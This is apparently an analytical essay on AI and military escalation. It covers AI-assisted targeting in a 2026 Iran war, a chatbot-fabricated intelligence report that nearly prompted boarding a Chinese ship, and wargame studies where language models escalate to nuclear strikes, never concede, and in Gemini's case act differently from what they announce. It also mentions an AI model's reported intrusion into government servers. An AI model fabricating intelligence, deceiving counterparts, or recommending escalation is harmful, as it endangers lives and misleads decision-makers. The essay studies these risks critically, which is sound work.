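The firing on the Missouri also stopped almost at once, because the battleship had no weapons set to fire back at an American frigate. Surprising interactions between machines are probably common, but only in some of them does each response trigger another. A firebreak after the first salvo could limit those without anyone having to predict every surprise.

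### How the clash looks from the capital

Suppose the exchange lasts a minute and sinks a Red patrol boat. Blue calls to say that its software fired by mistake. Red cannot inspect the software, and Blue would say the same thing if it had ordered the attack. Red's leaders may then mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. Payne's simulated leaders could make the same kind of mistake, because they saw a rival's accidental move but were not told it was an accident.

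In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that an OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers had raised "for the first time" the prospect of hostile acts by AI with no political decision behind them. Weapons have always been able to go off without one. The new risk from AI may be an accident that looks planned, because software can pick a target and take several sensible steps towards it.

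Even allies can struggle to establish who fired what. The United States and Kuwait both acknowledged a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait during the war with Iran. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reported that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot missile, while anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. Blue and Red would be trying to answer that kind of question with no shared records and little trust.

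The best objection to the flash-war argument is that leaders control most of what happens after the first minute of firing. Someone in Red's capital has to order the bombers into the air or the army over the border. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, by his own account ten minutes before it was due.

Leaders may find restraint easier when they lose a machine rather than people. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals respond to the shooting down of an aircraft, which was crewed in some games and a drone in others. Teams that had lost a drone retaliated less severely. This supports the objection as long as the automated clash destroys only machines. If it kills sixty sailors, leaders still have a choice, but they make it while the public is grieving and their forces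 are already on alert.

### People in command of AI-enabled forces

Wargames can explore how people would use such forces before a government faces a real crisis. RAND ran an early one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players commanded American, allied and Chinese forces in a future East Asian crisis, using both crewed and uncrewed systems that they could set to different levels of autonomy.

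The players switched systems to more autonomous modes to signal resolve, much like Schelling's driver throwing away the steering wheel. The systems' speed then led to inadvertent escalation when machines in autonomous mode used force in an unforeseen situation where their commanders did not want to shoot. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

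This was one game, played before today's language models existed. In such games umpires usually decide what the machines do, so the escalation partly reflects what the umpires thought autonomous weapons were like. The players' behaviour is better evidence, because they chose to use autonomy as a threat without being told to. People who do this remove their own chance to intervene when they are most likely to need it.

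*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a later game with far more players, run by Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and other researchers at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution. The 214 players, all national security experts, worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The researchers varied what they told the teams about their AI-enabled weapons, including how accurate the weapons were and how well their crews had trained. A team that worried about unreliable weapons could restrict their use, but an accident-prone machine cannot restrict itself.

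The published findings mostly compare the experts with language models playing the same game. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. A more basic limit of the game as a test of the flash-war argument is that its teams discussed their decisions and set policy for the weapons, rather than trying to interrupt them during a fight. A direct test would give only some commanders a working halt button and vary how many seconds they had to press it.

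### Targeting at speed in the war with Iran

The American war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, was the first large demonstration of AI in choosing targets. The central system in press accounts is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In a conversation for the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson said its parent programme, Project Maven, started with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. It grew into a shared digital map of the battlefield, on which staff can combine intelligence and work on targets.

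Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that in the first 24 hours the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Spending half an hour checking each target would have taken 500 hours of work that day, enough to fill eight-hour shifts for about 63 people. A large headquarters could find that many people, but only if its commanders thought checking was worth it.

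One of the early strikes hit a school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that investigators found two main failures: staff had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and the military's data systems were not connected to one another. CNN's sources also blamed outdated intelligence for the coordinates. These reports did not make clear whether anyone had checked the target, or whether the software made the error more likely than older methods would have. Outdated information can also mislead careful officers who plan strikes by hand, but a staff that works through a thousand targets in a day will reach the bad entries in its database sooner and have less time to spend on each.

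Leaders in Washington had decided to attack before the software produced the day's targets, and people ordered the strikes, so none of this was a flash war. The system sped up targeting, which is different from making the political conflict escalate faster. Commanders who can plan strikes faster may still have to wait for permission to launch them.

Once fighting starts, its speed can contribute to escalation. If one strike in a hundred hits something the enemy regards as off limits, a force that makes 100 strikes a day will hit such a target about once a day, and a force that makes 1,000 will do so about ten times. Leaders who would have noticed and discussed the first mistake may instead learn of ten at once. The other side also has less time between strikes to offer terms or decide whether it wants to.

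### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 the American news site The Intercept published *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The headline seemed to describe a real near-miss, and Biddle wrote that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". His account comes from a CNN story published ten days earlier, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

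CNN, citing four anonymous people familiar with the episode, reported that in the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that the other two said military aircraft were already in the air.

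According to the fullest retelling, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary, checked intelligence. On the Vincennes, the "F-14" label on the large screen had similarly made a guess look reliable.

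Officials stopped the operation after looking more closely at the intelligence behind the report, according to Schuler and an AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither identifies the officials. The Jerusalem Post instead credits a Special Operations Command analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report. That seems inconsistent with the rest of the story, in which the analyst had used the chatbot, and it may be a misreading of CNN. Neither Schuler nor AFP gives a figure for how long the officials had or how close the boarding party was to the ship.

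CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP.

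Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which cites public reporting and describes the incident as an aborted operation driven by "potential AI-hallucination". The letter shows that senior members of Congress took the story seriously, but it does not independently confirm it.

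One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war", but this claim is weaker than the claim about the ship. The source may have known a lot about the operation but was guessing how China would have responded to a boarding. Neither Schuler nor AFP describes any Chinese military reaction.

In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Inspectors found no such chemicals. American intelligence had made this sort of mistake without a chatbot. The affair angered Beijing and embarrassed Washington, but did not lead to fighting. A forced boarding during a war would have been much more dangerous, especially if the crew resisted or a Chinese warship was nearby.

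On the reported facts, the episode doesn't fit the flash-war argument. No weapon acted by itself, and no rival system responded. People read a false report and began a deliberate operation, much as Johnson's government did after the false report from the Gulf of Tonkin, and other people stopped the operation. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so unless it was close to port, officials could probably have spent hours checking the report before launching any aircraft. They seem to have hurried more because the report's conclusion was alarming than because the ship left them little time.

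### Does faster analysis give leaders more time?

Software that sorts intelligence quickly ought to help in a crisis. If Blue's staff needs six hours to work out what Red's army is doing and AI cuts that to one, Blue's prime minister gains five hours to consult allies or telephone Red. Defenders of military AI can fairly argue that slow staff work has made leaders rush in the past, since they often receive the facts when it is nearly too late to use them.

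This works only if commanders use the time saved by the software to deliberate. A commander may instead act five hours earlier, particularly if he believes that Red's commander will. According to The Jerusalem Post, American officials value AI partly because it speeds up decisions about which targets to strike and which forces to move. In the first days of the Iran war, at least some of the time saved seems to have gone into striking more targets.

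AI can also speed up writing analysis more easily than checking it. Suppose a chatbot lets an analyst write 20 reports a day instead of four, but the reviewing officer can still check only four. The other 16 then go out unreviewed, and they look just as professional as the four that were checked. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, made a similar point to the Global Times about speed taking precedence over verification. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard in the American military and intelligence agencies for verifying what AI produces.

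The number of people with such tools is growing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give leading AI models to all three million of the Pentagon's military and civilian staff. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two more commercial chatbots became available through the department's own system at the end of August. Most of this use will be routine office work unrelated to any crisis.

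But the ship incident began with one analyst and a question about a manifest. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI outside the nuclear system can give leaders false confidence in the information behind a nuclear decision. Keeping a person in charge of the launch does not remove that danger. It would help if the analyst's command required a second person to read the original manifest before anyone sent up aircraft on an AI-assisted report.

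## How AI models behave in simulated crises

The chatbot in the Chinese ship case got a fact wrong. If officers also ask chatbots what to do next, they could get bad advice even when the facts are right, such as a recommendation to use force too readily. Researchers have tested for this by having language models play national leaders in wargames, which are simulated conflicts where players make decisions and see the consequences.

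### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented countries in a simulated world. The models tended to start arms races, their escalation was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Each game had eight countries and lasted 14 simulated days, and the models chose from 27 actions, according to Elbaum and Panter (2025), who reran part of the experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

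*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, used the Taiwan wargame described earlier to compare 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (The figure of 214 players given earlier comes from another version of the study.) GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to escalate. GPT-3.5 more often let the new AI weapon fire by itself, and GPT-4 more often let it pick targets. The second move showed no clear pattern.

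The result also depended on how the researchers prompted the models. When the models simulated a discussion among the players before deciding, their choices became more aggressive and closer to the experts'. Models that answered directly were therefore less aggressive than the experts, though by a crude measure that counts gathering foreign intelligence as an aggressive act. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so a planner could not use these models to study how a divided cabinet behaves.

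Newer models have long since replaced all of these. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 somewhat later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1. Those 12 are now out of date too.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne's 21 games are the most detailed test of more recent models, though their makers have since released newer ones. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 329 turns. One side led State Alpha, which had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other led State Beta, which had 347 warheads but a larger army of 140 divisions. Payne based the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha's young, Harvard-educated president and Beta's unpredictable party leader clearly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev.

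In each turn, the model assessed the situation, including how far it could trust the other side's announcements. It then forecast the opponent's next move and chose its own announcement and action. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first. With some exceptions, the side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a big enough lead ended the game.

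The models differed in how closely their actions matched their announcements. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in most of its more serious moves it went further than it had announced. Gemini 3 Flash did what it announced only half the time. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a deliberate tactic. The briefing for Beta's leader may have contributed to this, because it described him as unpredictable whichever model played him. But Payne had each model play both sides and found that the differences between models persisted, so the briefing can't fully explain them.

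The simulation gave each move at the nuclear level, including a threat, a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally ending up one to three steps higher. Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, even though the instructions raised the possibility, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human habit of attributing other people's behaviour to their character and overlooking their circumstances. But by his counts, at most about one nuclear-level move in six was an accident, so a player who assumed that all of them were deliberate would usually have been right.

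### What the deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. In all but one of these, one side built a big enough lead to win outright, and half of them ended well before the deadline. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. The average level of action is measured on a scale from 0, a return to the starting positions, to 1,000, an all-out nuclear attack.

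| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average level of action, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187, then 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78, then 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183, then 180 |

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. The median of its highest move in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and giving a last warning before doing so). It reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and in several games they did so again just before GPT-5.2 escalated.

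The deadline changed what the model could achieve through restraint. The model had as much opportunity to think on its last turn as on its first, so time pressure doesn't explain this behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a losing player values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and a nuclear disaster at −40, and that escalating brings victory half the time and disaster the other half. Escalating then has an expected value of 50 − 20 = 30. With many turns left, restraint might offer a 40% chance of recovering and winning, for an expected value of 40, so the player should hold back. On the last turn, restraint means certain defeat, with a value of 0, so the same player should escalate.

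In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover", which fits this account. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but these match what the rules rewarded. The best choice in the example also depends heavily on the value assigned to a disaster. At −200, escalating would be worth −50, and restraint would be right even on the last turn. Payne's rules for victory counted territory but not deaths.

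The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended games, which were about alliances and about rising and declining powers. One deadline scenario told each side that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another warned of the destruction of the regime and said that all options had to be considered, despite the taboo on nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

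Payne reports that in early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even though it had been briefed that survival depended on attacking first. This suggests that the deadline itself affected the model's behavior, but Payne gives no figures for those rounds, and the win rates come from samples of only four and eight games. Whichever cause was responsible, his practical advice holds: a model that seems restrained in one kind of scenario should be tested in others before anyone relies on its restraint.

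### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The study's most widely quoted result is that 95% of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Payne uses the 95% figure for two different things. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another it is the share in which at least one side reached the level of tactical use. Both can be true, since each would mean 20 games out of 21. GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling, so it would be the one game without tactical use.

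But that second count covers every move at level 450 or above, and two of the options above 450 are threats. A side that aimed its missiles at cities and demanded surrender would count as having crossed the threshold for use without firing anything. The appendix has no separate count of actual strikes. According to the appendix, though, sides made such threats before any nuclear use only three times, so the share of games with a nuclear strike is probably still high.

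All-out nuclear war was rare, and GPT-5.2 never chose it. It reached that level twice, but only because the accident rule escalated a less severe choice. In one case it had chosen a final warning. In the other it had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Those strikes were hardly restrained, but they were far less severe than an attack on the enemy's capital. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario.

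In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scoring probably explains some of it, because a side that moved down the escalation ladder lost territory to one that did not, and the models had evidence of this from earlier turns. A real government that gives up an outpost might get a ceasefire, a trade or a grateful ally in return.

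Payne also found that opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear moves. Without the same figure for conventional moves, it is hard to know whether nuclear moves in particular failed or whether these models rarely backed down from anything. The game also had no human players for comparison. Most people in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation chose to retaliate too, so a high rate of nuclear use in a game is not enough to show that models are more warlike than people.

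### Nuclear questions without a game to win

A much larger test had no opponent, score or final turn. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on 3 December, announced a set of nuclear-policy questions it had developed with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues put these questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

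Half the scenarios were about escalation. In these, a model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The two nuclear options together made up from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

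Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared with Payne's. In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear option about four percentage points more often with these prompts. Such language alone evidently does not make it recommend nuclear force reliably. Something else in Payne's deadline games probably contributed to the jump, such as the last turn, the score or the long exchange with an opponent who kept escalating.

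The models also gave inconsistent answers. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

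The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the added sentences. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time on average when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap could come from a prejudice absorbed from the training text or reflect how the countries differ. Models advising China, for instance, often cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because there is no neutral standard to compare them with. They also had no answers from human experts to the same questions.

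A test of newer models suggests that the enemy's nationality can matter too. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker form of this pattern, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not show it. This is a single dilemma from a hobby project and is weak evidence about escalation over many turns. But if three models from one company with the same version number can differ this much, a result for one model is a poor guide to how its successors will behave.

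### Why the models escalated

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. One is that the developers' training gives each model its own tendencies. Payne suggests that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out, so that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome the reluctance. GPT-4-Base had not undergone this training and escalated most in the 2024 experiment, which is consistent with this explanation. Differences between models in identical scenarios also fit it. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16. Payne points out that outsiders cannot confirm the cause, because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its training.

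*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Schelling and Kahn, are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer deal with how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after the first strike. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, whose minutes rarely end up in training data.

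There is some evidence for this from other languages. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent tested whether a language's associations could make a model more restrained. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Earlier work had found that prompts in other languages can get round a model's safety training, so one might have expected more strikes in Japanese. Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki is a plausible reason for the difference. However, training text cannot be the whole explanation, because the big models were presumably trained on most of the same strategists' work and still behaved very differently in Payne's games.

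The third explanation is that the games themselves produce the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three small tests at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis, set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. In the first test, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

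League and Dawson ran each test only a few times, and they acknowledge that so few runs can prove little. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since his had assigned goals and a menu of moves. Models in the benchmark also picked from a list but almost never chose a nuclear strike, which suggests that a menu alone is not enough to make models choose one. But those models had no opponent and no later turns, so a menu might still matter in a longer game, where a model sees "limited nuclear use" among its options every turn.

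Even if the goal turns out to be the cause, the models' behaviour would still be a concern, because a defence ministry that consults a model will also give it a goal, which may well be to settle a dispute on favourable terms. A human staff officer with the same instruction would normally assume some unstated limits. If a model does not, its developers and users need to know. Lamparth and colleagues saw a small version of this problem. When they added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalating the crisis. It may have given more weight to the first priority, which was to protect American lives.

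### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose a test that would need only a few hundred games. Researchers would take one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and independently vary whether the players choose their own goals or receive them and whether they write their own moves or pick from a menu, which makes four conditions. If nuclear use is common whenever the researchers assign a goal, regardless of how players enter moves, the assigned goal is responsible. If it is common only when players pick from a menu, the menu is responsible. If it is about equally common in all four conditions, neither factor matters much, and the explanation must lie in the model or in some other part of the game.

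With 100 games in each condition, the margin of error on a rate of 50% would be about ten percentage points either way, which is enough to detect a large effect. Adding a deadline to half the games in each condition, and changing nothing else, would also settle the question Payne's design left open. Both halves should use the same description of the stakes, so that the only difference is whether the game has a last turn.

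This design still could not separate the effects of a model's training text from those of its later training, because a single model has had both. To separate them, researchers could compare a model before and after RLHF, or train a copy of it further on writing about how wars and crises end. They would also have to repeat the games with other models, because running one model a thousand times would measure that model precisely, including any bias it has, but would not show whether other models share that bias.

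A model may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that recognises the Cuban missile crisis behind Payne's two invented states might similarly be drawing on what it has read about 1962. League and Dawson suggest starting from an accurate historical scenario and changing it step by step to find where a model stops following the historical record.

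### Reducing escalation with prompts and settings

Users may be able to reduce escalation even before anyone explains why it happens. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to rerun the neutral scenario from the 2024 experiment. They chose this model as a hard test because they assumed better-trained models would be easier to restrain. They ran ten simulations for each version and scored the countries' actions, giving negative points for peace talks and 60 for a nuclear attack.

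In one study, researchers first changed the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33, or by 48%. With the temperature back at 1, they then changed the instructions. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.76, or by 57%. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%, so having the model apply an idea seems to work better than just supplying it.

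The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six across eight countries and ten simulations. Escalation scores still rose over the 14 days, but the final day's score was about 40% lower than without the instruction.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results show that careless use exaggerates the problem, at least for this model. But they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so a model that gives in to every threat would score very well on their scale. That omission matters because GPT-5.2's opponents took advantage of its restraint in the open-ended games, and it lost all four. An instruction's reliability also depends on who writes it, since an officer who wants support for a strike can ask for a bold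 plan as easily as a cautious one.

A low temperature setting makes a model give its most likely answer more consistently, which helps if escalation comes from occasional odd choices. But if the most likely answer is bad, the officer will keep getting the same bad advice and may take the consistency as a sign of confidence.

### From a model's choice to a leader's decision

Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that the realistic concern is that they will influence the people who do. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little insight into how human leaders would behave. League and Dawson partly agree, but they expect teams of people and AI systems to make more of these decisions in future, so they also want to study the models' role.

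The effect of a model's tendency to escalate depends on when people follow its advice. In a hypothetical example, suppose a president would escalate in 10% of crises without the model, and the model recommends escalation in 30%, independently of what the president thinks. If he gives way in a quarter of all their disagreements, he will escalate in 15% of crises. If he gives way in a quarter of the disagreements where the model advises restraint, and never in the others, he will escalate in about 8%. The same model could therefore make war more or less likely, and games between two AI players can't show which because they don't include a person deciding whether to follow the advice.

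The games are more useful for finding faults in the models. If a model that a ministry plans to buy recommends a nuclear strike in one run and talks in the next, that inconsistency matters whether or not the model behaves like a president. A game that reveals no faults is weaker evidence, because the next crisis may not resemble any that the testers thought of. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, recommends using open-ended wargames as stress tests. He argues that no wargame involving language models should inform plans or crisis decisions without a documented case for its safety that others can audit. He worries, among other things, that a model may act as both player and umpire, so that its wording determines what a country attempts and what happens as a result.

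The experts and the models in the Taiwan wargame played separately, so the game could not show how leaders respond to a model's advice. A follow-up could give some teams of experts a model to consult, others a human adviser and others no adviser. If researchers also randomly assigned advice favouring force or restraint, as Horowitz and Kahn did with right and wrong advice about aircraft, they could measure whether people follow a machine's advice to strike as readily as its advice not to.

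## What past crises teach about controlling escalation

Most advice on controlling escalation comes from history, because no experiment can make its participants responsible for a real war. Alexander George, a political scientist at RAND, drew on the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis in *Presidential Control of Force* (1967). His requirements for controlling escalation became a starting point for later work on crisis management.

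### What George asked of leaders

Korea was George's example of failure. After American-led forces won a major victory at Inchon in September 1950, President Truman's government expanded its aim to unifying Korea. Truman told General Douglas MacArthur that if Chinese troops appeared, he should keep fighting as long as he judged that he had "a reasonable chance of success". By mid-November, Truman's three chief advisers worried that MacArthur had spread his forces dangerously thin, but none told Truman, because each thought someone else should. Later that month, a Chinese offensive forced MacArthur's army into a long retreat. MacArthur had stayed within his instructions, but Truman had lost control of the risks by letting him decide how much risk to take.

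George's example of success was Kennedy's handling of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. From published accounts of the Executive Committee's debates, he extracted seven criteria for using force. Together with what he wrote about Kennedy's aims, they amount to five main requirements:

- Political control: the president approves each military move, follows how officers carry it out and can change it.
- Pauses: military operations stop or slow down long enough for the opponent to understand a move and reply.
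- Matched signals: military moves fit the stated demand, suggesting neither a larger aim nor a smaller one, and diplomacy accompanies them.
- Limited aims: the president seeks something specific and decides what it is worth before deciding what to risk for it.
- A way out: no move forces the opponent to hit back at once, and the opponent can comply without humiliation.

George also wanted military action to be accurate and to avoid looking like the start of a large war. By his count, an air strike on the missile sites failed five of the seven criteria, while a naval blockade met four and was doubtful on two.

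This scoring is weaker evidence than it looks, because George took the criteria from accounts of how Kennedy's advisers came to prefer the blockade, and the blockade was therefore bound to do well. The missile crisis can illustrate what the requirements involve in practice, but testing whether they work takes evidence from other crises.

### Why leaders resist these requirements

Each requirement can mean giving up a military advantage. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's aides, wrote that the blockade's greatest drawback compared with an air strike was that it gave the Soviet crews time to make the missiles operational. Limited aims leave an enemy in place, an outcome MacArthur rejected when he said there was "no substitute for victory". Commanders also tend to regard political limits as interference, especially when those limits make a mission harder or increase losses.

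Control can even weaken a threat. Schelling's driver in a game of chicken wins by showing that he can no longer steer. A president who visibly approves every move and can halt any of them gives the opponent less reason to fear that the crisis will escalate beyond his control.

The value of a pause depends on the opponent's motives, as in the spiral and deterrence models. A 12-hour halt gives frightened generals time to learn that no attack is coming, but generals who are planning an attack can use it to prepare.

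George argued that military strength does not by itself give a president a usable option. In the Cuban missile crisis, the air strike was first proposed as a quick "surgical" attack on the missile sites. Planners then added airfields, air defences and nuclear storage sites until it became a massive bombardment, and they still could not rule out that a missile would survive and be fired. The strike was more likely than a blockade to destroy the missiles, but Kennedy would not accept the risk of starting with it.

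### Cuba: six days and a blockade

The most valuable pause of the crisis was the six days between Kennedy learning of the missiles, on 16 October 1962, and announcing the discovery, on 22 October. During that time, neither the public nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was waiting for his answer. The first day's discussion turned quickly to bombing, so a president who had to answer that day would probably have ordered an air strike. The time also let Kennedy hear other ideas. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, met him privately on 16 October and then suggested negotiating a missile swap, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. Kennedy eventually agreed to a swap.

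The blockade gave both leaders more chances to pause. Kennedy could start it without firing a shot and tighten it in steps. Khrushchev could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away, and the famous "eyeball to eyeball" confrontation between American and Soviet ships never happened.

Kennedy also met the requirement of limited aims. He demanded the removal of the missiles but not the overthrow of Fidel Castro. This probably mattered a good deal, because Khrushchev could give up the missiles and keep his ally. It also let Kennedy pledge not to invade Cuba, which he could hardly have done while demanding a new government there.

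During the Cuban Missile Crisis, signals were hard to match to events because Washington and Moscow had no direct line and diplomatic telegrams took hours. *The Secret Deal*, published on the school history site AwesomeStories, describes critical messages leaving by Western Union bicycle courier. Slow messages gave both leaders time to think, but events could overtake a letter before anyone had read it.

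### Cuba: 27 October

Political control failed on both sides on the same day. At about noon in Washington, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska (National Security Archive, 2008, based on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs). Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had been collecting air samples near the North Pole when the northern lights stopped him from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him. American officers followed the chase by intercepting Soviet communications, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not hear of it until 1:41 p.m., after Maultsby had left Soviet airspace. McNamara told Kennedy four minutes later. The two American fighters that went to guide Maultsby home carried nuclear weapons. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber and been pushed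 into "a fateful step".

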